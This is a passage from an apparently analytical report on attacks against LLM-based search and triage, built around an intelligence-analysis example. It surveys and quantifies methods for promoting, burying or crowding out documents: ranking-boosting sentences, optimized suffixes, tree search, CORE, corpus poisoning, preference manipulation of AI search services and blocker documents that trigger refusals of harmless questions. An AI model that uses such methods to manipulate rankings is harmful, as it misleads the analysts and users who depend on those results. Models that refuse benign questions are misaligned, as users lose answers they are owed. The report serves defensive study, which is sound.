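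The strongest recent results come from Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*. They trained language models to write a single fluent sentence that raises a document's rank without answering or repeating the query. To collect examples, they had a model propose sentences, inserted each one at different points in a document and checked whether a ranker moved the document up. They trained the sentence-writing models first on the sentences that worked, then on pairs contrasting a sentence that moved its document into the top ten with one that just missed.

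In the main test, each query had easy target documents, initially ranked between 51st and 100th, and hard ones, initially ranked between 996th and 1,000th. The better of the two writers moved 44.5 percent of the easy targets and 22.2 percent of the hard ones into the top ten. On the same documents, IDEM moved 32.1 percent of the easy and 8.3 percent of the hard targets, while PRADA moved 1.2 percent of the easy targets and none of the hard ones. The added text was only about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the altered documents scored about as well for fluency as the originals.

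An adversary who cannot reach an agency's ranker needs the same sentences to work on other models. They worked nearly as well on two other cross-encoders, with 43.1 percent of easy targets reaching the top ten on each. All three cross-encoders were trained on the same collection of search data, which may partly explain this. The rate for easy targets fell to 27.6 percent on a newer embedding model and 19 percent on RankZephyr, a language model that orders whole lists. For hard targets, the rate fell to about 5 percent on both of these models.

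These figures are probably close to a best case for the attacker, who knew the exact query and the documents that ranked highest. Bigdeli and colleagues say that the trained writer needs no further access to the target ranker, but their procedure still tries several sentences and keeps the one that a ranker places highest. A foreign service would have to use a public ranker for that step. All the target documents, even the hard ones, came from the top thousand results of a word-matching search, so none was as unrelated to the query as a random passage.

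Documents far from the query's topic were still somewhat harder to promote. Bigdeli and colleagues counted an attempt on a hard target as a failure if the document did not reach the top 50, and had a language model sort 100 such failures by cause. In 67 of them, the added sentence was about a related but different subject. In another example, a document about waiting times for disability hearings fell short of its target rank for a query about the length of a day on Venus, even with an added sentence about Venus.

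### What passes a threshold of 2

Suppose the agency in the shipyard example has a model score every document from 0 to 3 and sends an analyst anything that scores at least 2. If the model's scores match the human assessor's, only invoice A and chat B reach the analyst.

The front company now wants the analyst to read its press release. It could add the words of the likely query, or write a release that includes a harmless answer to the question. Tamber and Lin's results give a rough idea of how often each approach would work. The table shows the percentage of planted documents that would pass at a threshold of 2 and a stricter threshold of 3.

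| Planted document | GPT-4o, threshold 2 | GPT-4o, threshold 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, threshold 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage with the query added once | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Relevant passage with one unrelated sentence | 97.9 | 53.2 | 59.5 | 22.6 |
| Model-written answer of about 100 words with one unrelated sentence | 99.8 | 98.6 | 95.3 | 0.4 |

With GPT-4o, a threshold of 2 stops all the crude attempts and very few of the others. With Llama, it stops nearly all the crude attempts and about 40 percent of the relevant passages with a stray sentence, but only about 5 percent of the model-written answers. Raising the threshold to 3 would stop almost all the model-written answers with Llama, but would make hardly any difference with GPT-4o. The higher threshold would also discard chat B.

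A threshold also doesn't limit how many documents pass. Suppose ten genuine documents pass one day and the analyst has time to read 20. If the adversary plants 100 relevant passages with a stray sentence in each, about 98 of them will pass GPT-4o, leaving the analyst with 108 documents. If these appear in random order, the chance that the analyst reads invoice A falls from 100 percent to about 19 percent, even though its score is still 3.

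## Can rewording move a document up a ranked list?

Rewording can move a document up a ranked list, but in the best-controlled tests the average rise was less than two places in a list of ten. Published results range from almost no effect to first place in four cases out of five, and much of that spread comes from how researchers ran their tests. Most of the tests used listwise ranking, where one document's wording can also change how the others rank.

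### Early claims of a 40 percent gain

Interest in the question grew after Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced the term generative engine optimization in *GEO*. They reported that rewriting a web page could raise its visibility in a model's answers by up to 40 percent. Adding citations, statistics and quotations from relevant sources helped significantly. They also reported promising results on a commercial engine with millions of users.

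Visibility here mainly meant the share of the answer's words that the model devoted to a page. Suppose a model writes a 200-word answer from five pages and devotes 50 words to one of them. If a rewrite of that page raises this to 70 words in an answer of the same length, the page's visibility has grown by 40 percent, even if the model still cites it third. Aggarwal and colleagues also published a version of the measure that accounted for position. Puerto and colleagues point out that scores on that version were generally lower, and conclude that the 40 percent figure doesn't contradict their own finding of almost no effect on order.

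### Gradients, tree search and plain rewriting

The most technical way to promote a document uses the ranker's own weights. A language model writes its ranking one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The attacker wants the ranking to open with the target's name, so the attacker measures how unlikely the model finds that opening:

loss = −(1/*m*) × sum of log *p*(*y*ₜ)

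Here *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the tokens of the target's name, and each *p* is the probability of that token given everything before it. The attacker adds a short string of text, called a suffix, to the target's description. The gradient shows roughly which changes to the suffix would lower the loss most. The attacker tries the most promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats this hundreds of times.

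STS (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) optimizes only the target's rank, and its suffixes read unnaturally. StealthRank (Tang and colleagues, 2025) also favors fluent text and avoids promotional words. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAF, short for Rank Anything First, which builds the suffix from left to right. RAF gives more weight to natural wording where the text so far makes the next word easy to predict, and more to the target's rank where many words would fit.

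A suffix from a "stealthy" method can still contain a command. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes one that StealthRank produced for a blender, in which garbled text ends with an instruction to promote the product. That is hijacking, so StealthRank's results are weak evidence about how text without commands affects rankings.

An attacker can use tree search without the ranker's weights, as long as the ranker accepts lists and returns rankings. Pfrommer and colleagues applied it to product rankings in 2024, adapting a method for getting around chatbots' safety rules. A language model proposes several additions to the target's description, and the ranker ranks the list with each one. The attacker keeps the additions that ranked the target highest, asks for variations on them and repeats the process for several rounds. According to Nimase and colleagues, the resulting texts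 also worked on commercial search engines.

Puerto and colleagues describe the texts from this original version of tree search as adversarial instructions, which would make them hijacking too. Nimase and colleagues told their attacking model to write natural product copy with no instructions to the AI, so their version is much better evidence about covert manipulation.

In plain rewriting, a language model rewrites the description in a fixed style without access to the ranker. It might make the text more authoritative, or add quotations, statistics or citations. The content improvement style combines several of these changes, and the LLM guidance style puts a summary written for language models at the top. Plain rewriting is the most realistic option for a foreign intelligence service because it requires no access to the target's system.

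### Rewriting had less effect than position

Puerto and colleagues' C-SEO Bench is the broadest test of plain rewriting, with more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Its six domains are retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. When the researchers added LLM guidance to retail products, 61 percent kept their place, 26 percent rose and 13 percent fell. The average gain was 0.36 places, the largest from any rewriting style in any domain. Placing a retail product first in the model's input raised it by an average of 2.77 places.

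News is probably the domain most like triage, since each query came with about eight articles on the same event. No rewriting style raised an article's average place there, but moving an article to the front of the input raised it by 0.70 places. Some edits lowered a document's place. For example, adding statistics to documents in the debate domain lowered them by an average of 0.80 places.

These figures come from GPT-4o-mini. On the other model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, every rewriting style lowered the average place of retail products.

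An adversary who only polishes a document should therefore expect little improvement in its rank. But Puerto and colleagues' rewriters received no feedback from the ranker, and an attacker who can see how each version ranks might do much better.

### CORE and its high promotion rates

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, tested whether an attacker could raise a product's rank by editing its text. They chose 3,000 products in 15 categories, collected the top ten Amazon results for each, and always tried to promote the item listed last. Without edits, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 never placed that item in the top five. With the best version of their method, CORE, it came first 80.3 percent of the time and in the top five 91.4 percent.

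CORE starts from the ranking the attacker wants. A language model drafts an argument for that ranking from a shopper's point of view, and the attacker adds the draft to the target's description. The ranker then ranks the ten items. If the result is too different from the desired ranking, a language model revises the draft and the ranker runs again. The finished text is either a passage of comparative reasoning or a fake customer review. Twenty people rated the reviews 4.6 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.7 for unedited descriptions.

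The high success rates apply to an attacker who can practice on the same ranker and list that the user will see. The ten items were also close substitutes, because they all came from one product search. A target that starts in last place has the most room to rise, so these rates are not comparable with averages over targets that start anywhere in the list.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), including three of CORE's four authors, tested CORE on newer systems in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They invented 80 brands and published six web pages for each, all describing products with the same specifications. They took one description from a template and used five methods, including CORE, to rewrite it for the other pages. They then gave the links to ChatGPT with GPT-6, Grok in Expert mode and Gemini 3.6 Thinking, and asked for a ranking.

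If wording made no difference, CORE's page would come first about 17 percent of the time. It came first for 76 percent of brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini. The template description ranked lowest on average on all three, so even the weaker rewrites helped. One of those weaker rewrites adds statistics, some of which were invented. A checking program flagged all 80 of its descriptions for figures that the product specifications didn't support.

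CORE had an advantage on ChatGPT because the researchers had used ChatGPT's own rankings to revise CORE's text for products that didn't win at first. The products' specifications were also identical, so little besides wording and small differences in price could affect the rankings. Prices stayed within 0.2 percent of a brand's base price, but the differences still seem to have mattered. With equal prices, CORE came first for 82.5 percent of brands on Gemini instead of 66.3 percent. Wording should count for less when one document answers the question and the others don't, as with invoice A in the shipyard example.

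Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, gave almost the opposite result. It ranked CORE's text first for only 2.6 percent of brands and 5.6 out of six on average. The template description came first most often. Yet in Jin and colleagues' tests, the older Claude 4 had the highest promotion rates of the four models. Text that raises a document's rank on one model can lower it on a later model from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't penalize all rewriting, since it ranked text from another method, E-GEO, nearly as high as the template.

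### The order of the documents

Jin and colleagues describe the effect of position with a simple formula. If an item is in place *k* in the model's input, then:

log P(item comes first) = *f*(text, query) − λ*k* + *c*

The function *f* measures how well the text suits the query, *c* is a constant, and λ is the penalty for each place further down. The penalty applies to a logarithm, so each place divides the chance of coming first by the same factor. If that factor is two, the item listed tenth has 1/512 of the chance of an equally good item listed first, and an attacker's text in tenth place has to make up that whole difference.

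In their own experiments, the CORE researchers added a different kind of text to each of the top three candidates for each product and tried all six orders. On GPT-4o, the item with the fake review came first between 26.5 and 75 percent of the time, depending on the order.

Kong and colleagues found the same on ChatGPT, where CORE's page came first for 73.8 percent of brands when its link was last in the list and 93.8 percent when its link was first. On Gemini, CORE's page came first for 82.5 percent of brands when the links were in random order, but for only 23.8 percent when its link was always last and 28.8 percent when it was always first. Unless Gemini favors links in the middle of a list, something other than position must have differed between these runs.

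In a triage system, the earlier stages usually decide the order in which the language model reads the documents. If the agency passes documents along in order of score, added text that inflates a document's retriever or reranker score both gets it onto the shortlist and gives it a better place in the language model's input.

The target's starting position also affects how far the early results for gradient suffixes can be trusted. According to Xing and colleagues, the original tests of STS and StealthRank always listed the target last. They repeated the comparison with shuffled lists of books, cameras and coffee machines on four open models, giving 12 combinations of product and model. They assumed an unedited target would place 5.5 on average. STS never beat that figure, StealthRank beat it in only five combinations, and RAF beat it in all 12, with average places between 2.36 and 5.33.

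The 5.5 baseline is only an assumption, however. If a ranker would have put a camera eighth without any edit, an average of sixth place after editing would be a gain.

### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

Nimase and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring every target before and after the edit. (Their GEO-BENCH is unrelated to the query set that Aggarwal and colleagues released under almost the same name.) They compared 15 methods on 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and used each of the 729 items as the target once. For each target, the ranker read the list in ten random orders, and the researchers took the median of the target's ten ranks. Four language models served as rankers, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main one.

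They measured success by normalized rank gain:

gain = (place before − place after) / (number of items − 1)

On a ten-item list the divisor is 9, so a gain of 0.179 equals about 1.6 places. A target that moves from last to first scores 1, but most targets start higher and have less room to rise. If each item takes a turn as the target, the average starting place is about 5.5, so an attack that always reached first place would have an average gain of 0.5. A gain of 0.179 is a little over a third of that maximum.

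| Method | Average gain on Llama 3.1 8B | Places on a ten-item list | Targets newly moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Content improvement | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Adding quotations | 0.105 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Adding citations | 0.098 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Adding statistics | 0.090 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.7 | 9% |
| LLM guidance | 0.079 | 0.7 | 15% |
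| One persuasive addition, no feedback | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% |
| RAF | 0.026 | 0.2 | 6% |
| STS (30 targets only) | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0% |

The averages probably combine many small changes with a few large jumps. Tree search moved 24 percent of targets from a lower place to first. If those targets started sixth on average, their rise alone would account for 1.2 places of the 1.6-place average gain. The jumps would affect an analyst who reads only the top few documents much more than the average suggests.

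The gradient methods did worst, even though two of them had the ranking model's weights for all five datasets and STS had them for one. Nimase and colleagues assumed that an attacker with the weights would still not know the prompt in use, so they optimized the suffixes under a different prompt. Under these conditions, ordinary persuasive writing carried over to the new prompt better than the optimized strings did.

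Tree search was the only method that could test its text under the actual prompt, and it needed an average of 74 rankings per target. When the same attacking model wrote a single addition without feedback, the gain was only 0.053. Feedback from the ranker therefore seems to matter more than knowledge of its weights. Tree search's lead over content improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and on GPT-4o-mini the two were about equal.

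A foreign service that can't query an agency's ranker could run tree search on a public model instead. Texts that tree search found on Llama also raised targets in the rankings of three other models, with gains of 0.187 on Mistral 7B, 0.160 on Qwen2.5 14B and 0.096 on GPT-4o-mini. But the test used the same prompt for every model, so it doesn't show how well the texts would work if both the model and the prompt were different.

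The gains also depended on the lists. Tree search gained 0.32 on the largest dataset, which had 399 products. On three small product catalogs that Kumar and Lakkaraju released with STS, no method gained more than 0.063.

### Why the results for plain rewriting differ

Nimase and colleagues agree with Puerto and colleagues about the weakest styles. Making text more fluent, simpler, more technical or richer in unusual words gained at most 0.03 on any of the four language models. They disagree more about the stronger styles. Both groups used GPT-4o-mini as a ranker. Content improvement raised targets by about 0.7 places on a ten-item list in GEO-BENCH, but raised retail products by 0.18 places in C-SEO Bench.

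One likely reason is that the ranker received different kinds of request. C-SEO Bench used specific searches and questions, while GEO-BENCH used only a category, such as news articles or blenders. A request that vague leaves little basis for ranking the texts except how well each one presents its subject. An analyst's query is usually more specific, so C-SEO Bench is the better guide in this respect.

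The two groups also measured order differently. Puerto and colleagues recorded the order in which the model cited the documents in a written answer, and for products they asked it to recommend only five of the ten. Nimase and colleagues asked for a complete ranking and took the median over ten orders. This removes some random variation, so their method may detect effects that a single answer would obscure.

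### The same text, scored twice

The scoring method can change an attack's measured effect even when the attack text stays the same. Nimase and colleagues took suffixes generated by StealthRank's published code and scored them on Llama 3.1 8B with two different scripts. The average gain was 0.25, or about 2.3 places on a ten-item list, with StealthRank's own script, but 0.05, or less than half a place, with GEO-BENCH's. On the STS catalogs, switching from StealthRank's script to GEO-BENCH's reduced the gain from 0.43 to 0.03.

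The scripts differed in several ways. Chat models expect markers around each message that vary by model family, and StealthRank's script gave Llama 3.1 the markers for the older Llama 2. It also laid out the list and worded the request differently from GEO-BENCH's script, which took the median over ten shuffled orders. Nimase and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, so nobody knows which mattered most.

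Two of the four researchers behind GEO-BENCH helped create StealthRank, and one of those two also worked on RAF, so they had little reason to make these methods look weak.

StealthRank's original result may still be correct for the setup in which it was tested, but it is weak evidence about other setups, and an agency's triage prompt is almost certainly different. Results from different papers are also hard to compare, because which method is strongest depends on the test. When Jin and colleagues tested earlier methods on kitchen products, RAF put its target first 41 to 48.5 percent of the time, and tree search did so 29.5 to 34.5 percent of the time. In GEO-BENCH, tree search was far ahead of RAF.

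GEO-BENCH covers only short English texts, and most of its rankers are small by current standards. A gradient attacker who knew the prompt might also do much better. The benchmark's great advantage is that it tested every method on the same lists with the same ranking prompt.

### Cross-encoders and language models reward different edits

Largely the same methods worked best on all four language models, though the size of the gains varied. For each pair of models, Nimase and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when the methods rank in the same order for both models and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations were 0.84 to 0.94 between language models, but only 0.17 to 0.59 between the language models and a cross-encoder.

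The table compares the cross-encoder with Mistral 7B, usually the easiest of the four language models to influence, and GPT-4o-mini, the hardest.

| Method | Gain on Mistral 7B | Gain on GPT-4o-mini | Gain on the cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM guidance | 0.146 | 0.079 | 0.288 |
| One persuasive addition, no feedback | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.135 |
| Tree search | 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| Content improvement | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
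| StealthRank | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| Adding citations | 0.172 | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Adding statistics | 0.149 | 0.048 | −0.029 |
| Adding quotations | 0.177 | 0.071 | −0.103 |

LLM guidance probably did best on the cross-encoder because its opening summary repeats the product type, which matches the query. StealthRank's suffixes may have helped for a similar reason, since they tend to repeat product words. This fits Tamber and Lin's finding that rerankers respond strongly to wording shared with the query. Quotations and statistics made items more persuasive to the language models but didn't bring them closer to the query's wording. Nimase and colleagues didn't ask people which edits made the descriptions more useful, so it isn't clear which type of ranker was more often right.

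The disagreement matters when an agency uses both types in sequence. Tests of rewriting rarely cover this case because, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes, most of them keep the set of candidate documents fixed. Kong and colleagues cite one exception, SAGEO Arena, which follows rewritten pages through retrieval, reranking and the final answer. In its tests, an edit's benefit at the last stage could disappear if the edit hurt the page at an earlier stage.

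The front company in the shipyard example could make this mistake by filling press release E with admiring quotations from local officials. If a cross-encoder chooses the ten documents that a language model will rank, the quotations could push E off the shortlist before the language model reads it. An opening summary that mentions machine tools and the shipyard would be more likely to help at both stages.

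## Can an adversary keep a document from being seen?

An adversary can often keep an analyst from seeing a document, and in published tests the most reliable way is to bury it under other documents. Suppression is easier than promotion in one respect, because the adversary only has to make the document fail at one stage of the pipeline rather than do well at every stage. Researchers have tested four methods, each of which requires control over something different.

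| Route | What the adversary must control | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the document's score | The text of that document | A list without it |
| Crowd it out of the top results | Enough other documents that match the query | A list filled with other documents |
| Turn the model against it | One document that the model reads alongside it | A ranking or answer that neglects it |
| Make the system decline to answer | One document that the search returns for the query | A refusal |

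In the shipyard example, the supplier could use the first route to hide invoice A because it wrote the invoice. It would have to use one of the other routes to hide chat B, which two customs brokers wrote.

### Pushing a document out of its topic

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding a few tokens to a document, without changing the rest of its text, can hide it from a search. The attacker knows nothing about the query, the retriever or the other documents in the collection.

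The attack relies on how embedding models arrange texts. Documents on one topic tend to form a cluster, and a query on that topic usually falls inside it. To check this, Li and colleagues generated 240 documents on 24 topics. For most topics, nearly all documents on other subjects were further from the cluster than its own members were from each other. Different models form broadly similar clusters, so an edit that pushes a document out of its cluster on one model may do the same on another. An attacker who doesn't know the target model can therefore develop the edit on a surrogate, a freely available model that stands in for it.

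The attacker looks for the edited document *d*′ that solves:

minimize over *d*′ [ maximum over *X* in the topic of sim(*g*(*d*′), *g*(*X*)) ]

Here *g* is the surrogate's embedding, sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and *X* is any text on the topic. For each possible edit, the inner part finds the text on the topic closest to the edited document. The outer part finds the edit that makes this closest text as distant as possible. The analyst's query is also a text on the topic, so it can be no closer to the document than that text, as measured by the surrogate. Li and colleagues could not check every possible text, so they used sample queries from a language model and repeatedly adjusted them to be closer to the edited document.

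They added ten tokens to every relevant document in four parts of BRIGHT, a difficult search benchmark with at least 50,000 documents in each part. The table shows recall@50, the share of relevant documents that reached the top 50, averaged over the four parts.

| Retriever | Before | After | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.442 | 0.375 | 15% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.396 | 0.354 | 11% |
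| Jina Embeddings v3 | 0.434 | 0.408 | 6% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.428 | 0.405 | 5% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 0.419 | 0.399 | 5% |
| Granite Embedding R2 | 0.334 | 0.323 | 3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.333 | 0.329 | 1% |

The largest drop was on a model from the same family as the surrogate, Qwen1.5-4B, so that resemblance may explain some of the attack's success. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Embedding's developers may have trained it to resist such insertions, but they have no direct evidence. Even without an attack, every retriever left more than half of the relevant documents outside the top 50. An agency that used one of these retrievers on similarly hard queries would lose far more documents to ordinary misses than to this attack.

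Another test helps explain why the drops were small. Li and colleagues looked at cases where the edit had moved a document away from the query on the surrogate. In 59 to 80 percent of these cases, depending on the subject, the document also moved away on the target model, but its similarity to the query fell by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 8 percent. An edit like this could push out a document that barely made the cut-off, but a document near the top would probably stay near the top.

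A reranker can't recover documents the retriever missed. When Li and colleagues added rerankers to two retrievers, the attack still lowered nDCG in 23 of 24 comparisons. An analyst who opened an altered document would probably notice the added tokens, which look like random scraps of text and code, but an automatic check might miss them because the addition is so short. Only 3 to 11 percent of the altered documents had a higher perplexity than the document with the hundredth-highest perplexity in the original collection.

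The theory may be less useful for the subjects that interest intelligence services. Clustering was often weakest for politics. On Qwen1.5-7B, only 1 percent of the documents on other subjects were clearly outside the Chinese politics cluster, compared with 100 percent for chemical engineering. But the test is strict, and with ten documents per topic, a single odd one can ruin the result. Jina's model did well on Chinese politics but scored zero on American politics. Li and colleagues didn't try the attack itself on political documents.

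The method is poor at promotion because it works by moving a document out of the cluster where it belongs. An attacker can move a document out in many directions, but can raise one already inside only by moving it closer to a query the attacker doesn't know. Li and colleagues think a reversed version might move a document into an unrelated topic. In a small test, they treated one random economics document as the right answer to every query, and the reversed attack raised its recall@50 from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

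Asking a language model to write text that would bury a document backfired. On Qwen1.5-7B, it raised average recall@50 from 0.442 to 0.494, probably because the model wrote words related to the topic. Padding a document with unrelated sentences is cruder but needs no surrogate. The pollution effect that Fayyaz and colleagues measured suggests padding can work well if it is long enough.

### Crowding a document out

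Suppose a search returns 100 documents and the analyst reads the first ten. Invoice A would normally be third. Every planted document that outranks it pushes it down one place, so seven leave it in tenth place and an eighth pushes it out of view. If a document would normally be in place *r*, and *k* planted documents outrank it, the analyst misses it when:

*r* + *k* > 10

| Normal place | Planted documents needed to push it out of the top 10 | Planted documents needed to push it out of all 100 |
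|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 98 |
| 6 | 5 | 95 |
| 10 | 1 | 91 |

An adversary can make up for weak text by planting more documents, because not all of them have to outrank the invoice. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of doing so, 16 documents will hide the invoice about 60 percent of the time, 20 about 87 percent and 24 about 97 percent.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, found that planted documents took top-ten places almost one for one in a collection of 100,000 documents. One planted document took one place, five took five, and ten took all ten. Their attacker knew the query and the embedding model, which is close to the best case for an attacker. They also point out that the number needed doesn't grow with the collection, because planted documents compete only with those nearest the query. An agency holding two million documents would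 therefore be no better protected than one holding 100,000.

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with no knowledge of the retriever. For each of 300 queries about scientific claims, the attacker added five documents containing the query to a collection of 5,183. With a retriever that combined word matching and a simple measure of meaning, nDCG@10, which scores the ranking of the top ten results, fell from 0.465 to 0.183. But the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell only from 66 to 55 percent.

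The difference arises because five planted documents can push out only those that would have ranked sixth to tenth, and the best relevant document usually ranked higher. For an analyst who reads all ten results, the fall in nDCG greatly overstates the harm. The planted documents contained the query and text from a prompt injection benchmark, but documents containing only the query lowered nDCG by almost as much.

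An adversary may know only part of the query. For the longer queries, Sung and colleagues planted five documents containing two randomly chosen query words, about a fifth of the query. At least one of the five reached the top ten 39.5 percent of the time, and 89.5 percent of the time with four words. But getting one document into the top ten is much easier than filling it, so these rates overstate how often a partial guess would hide anything.

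Competition among adversaries makes it harder for each to promote a document but easier to crowd others out. When Sung and colleagues planted documents for all 300 queries at once, the share of queries with relevant evidence in the top ten fell further, to 41 percent, because documents planted for one query also appeared in the results for others. Several firms each trying to hide their own dealings with the shipyard would therefore help hide one another's.

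Genuine documents can crowd the right evidence out of search results. *Financial Evidence Crowding* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied searches of company reports, where a passage may match the question's company and topic but cover the wrong year or the wrong part of the business. In a test with 30 distracting passages, the right evidence reached the top ten 88 percent of the time when the distractors matched the details of the question, and 74 percent when they conflicted with one. The two sets of distractors were equally similar to the question in wording. In a search with no added distractors, the right evidence was often in the top 100 but not the top ten. In 43.5 percent of those cases, deleting the conflicting passages would have brought it into the top ten.

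A supplier could exploit this without forging anything. Real invoices for last year's deliveries, or for a different yard, would match most of an analyst's query. They could also mislead a model even if it had found the right invoice. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave search programs true documents that answered a slightly different question. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.3, though one model improved on one test because it used the extra facts as clues.

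Advertisers already plant documents on a large scale. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a paid network of 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms that had published about 466,000 promotional articles. Between 4.5 and 20 percent of the retrievable pages cited by nine AI search services came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known accounts, and the higher one includes all pages that name the client, some of which are probably honest coverage. The share can be much higher on a narrow subject. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant to rank makers of road bikes, 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the client's name or slogan in their titles.

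The network sells promotion, and Tang and colleagues didn't measure which pages it displaced. But the network shows that accounts with hardly any audience can supply a large share of what a model reads. Its accounts on one platform had a median of nine followers. Planting documents on public platforms would help an adversary only if the agency collects from those platforms. It would do little to hide an intercepted invoice if the analyst searches intercepts separately.

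### Turning the model against a rival source

An adversary's document can bias a model against a rival source only if the model reads both together, as in listwise ranking or when it writes an answer from several sources.

In the best-known demonstrations, from early 2024, Nestaas and colleagues tested what they call a preference manipulation attack on two deployed AI search services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. In one test, Bing recommended both of two invented cameras every time. After the attack was added to one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera about 2.5 times as often as the other. Since Bing had already recommended the attacker's camera every time, the whole effect came from Bing recommending the rival less often.

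An attacker can put the attack on a different page from the one it benefits. In another test, a third page contained text meant to promote one invented newspaper and censor the others. This worked on Bing at most 25 percent of the time, and more often on Perplexity. In 80 percent of the successful attempts on Bing, the answer didn't mention the page that contained the attack. The researchers also added a footnote to their own laboratory's GitHub page that called the page the only reliable source about the laboratory. Both services then often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, even though it was the top search result.

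Most of these attacks used commands. The plugin tests are better evidence about covert manipulation because exaggerated claims about competitors also worked in them. The products have also changed since 2024, when Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was adding protections.

Later work suggests that plain claims now work at least as well as commands. In *SIREN*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) saved the web pages that two Claude models had found for requests such as the best hotels in a city. They then edited one page at a time, with up to 20 attempts and feedback after each. The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, and successful edits worked again in new sessions about 80 percent of the time. Simple statements about rank and ready-made lists generally did better than commands. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites measurements on deployed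 systems in which text aimed at the language model succeeded where older search spam was filtered out.

Caville and colleagues measured whether the chosen business rose in the list but did not test whether particular rivals disappeared from it. When a new business enters a list of five at the top, only the last one drops off. Their tests are therefore good evidence that a page without commands can outrank its rivals, but weak evidence that it can make a model ignore a particular rival.

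It is also unclear how often anyone would use such attacks on the open web. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that Nestaas and colleagues showed how pages interfere with one another after retrieval, but not what stable outcome competition between real websites would reach. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, modeled that competition as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which sellers may hold back because they expect to face each other again. Capping the attacks' success rate did little to reduce the incentive to attack in this model. A foreign service that wants to discredit a leaked document has no such long-term relationship with the leaker, so it has less reason to hold back.

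### Making the system decline to answer

A blocker document leaves the relevant documents in the search results but keeps the model from using them. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, tested this on six small open models. They planted one document per question, and none of these documents contained commands. Depending on the model and setup, between 28 and 73 percent of the questions a system could previously answer went unanswered.

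The attacker had to know the exact question, plant a document, edit it repeatedly and read the system's answer after each edit. The published settings imply that each blocker document took roughly 5,000 answers on average. A foreign service could not do that on a classified network.

Blocker documents developed on one model also worked poorly on others, blocking at most 13 percent of questions on eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rewording the question reduced the blocking rate to 16 percent or less, even though the search usually still returned the planted document. Having more genuine documents in the results also lowered the rate. On one model, it fell from 72 percent with three retrieved documents to 26 percent with ten. The blocker documents were also easy to detect, with an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents.

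A model's general safety ranking did not predict how well it resisted blocking. Shafran and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B was the easiest of the models to block, although a widely used safety benchmark ranked it as more trustworthy than the two similar-sized models they compared it with. They suggest that a model trained to avoid harmful answers is more likely to decline to answer when a document makes a question look risky.

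Shafran and colleagues left open whether anyone could write blocker documents that contain no instructions, look natural to a human reader and are hard to detect automatically. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) largely showed that this is possible in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, where natural-looking documents made nine newer models, including GPT-5.2, decline harmless questions. Their attacker never queried the target system, so keeping a system on a classified network now offers little protection if the attacker can get a document into the collection and predict the question.

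Blocking matters most for systems that answer questions, like the chatbot that Unit 8200 was reportedly building. It would not stop a pointwise ranker from scoring invoice A. Of the four routes, only blocking gives the analyst an obvious reason to look further, since the others leave the analyst with a list or answer that may look complete. An analyst could still dismiss a refusal as a quirk of the model. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place even when there was no attack.

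## Can names, dates and places be altered between a document and a database?

Names, dates and places can be altered between a document and a database, most easily at the start, when software turns the file into text. Tests from 2026 show this for current commercial models. Evidence about later steps is less direct, because many attacks on name recognition date from 2021 to 2023 and targeted smaller models built only for that task.

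### Five steps from a sentence to a record

Suppose the service in the shipyard example obtains a freight agent's report with two useful sentences: "S. Yershov wants the crates in Kirovsk by 04/07. He will sign for them himself." The surname is transliterated from Russian, and it appears as Ershov in other documents. One town called Kirovsk is near St. Petersburg, and another is more than 800 kilometers away in the Murmansk region. The date could be July 4 or April 7.

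Turning these sentences into a database record takes five steps.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file | The full text, with a footnote explaining that dates put the day first | The text without the footnote |
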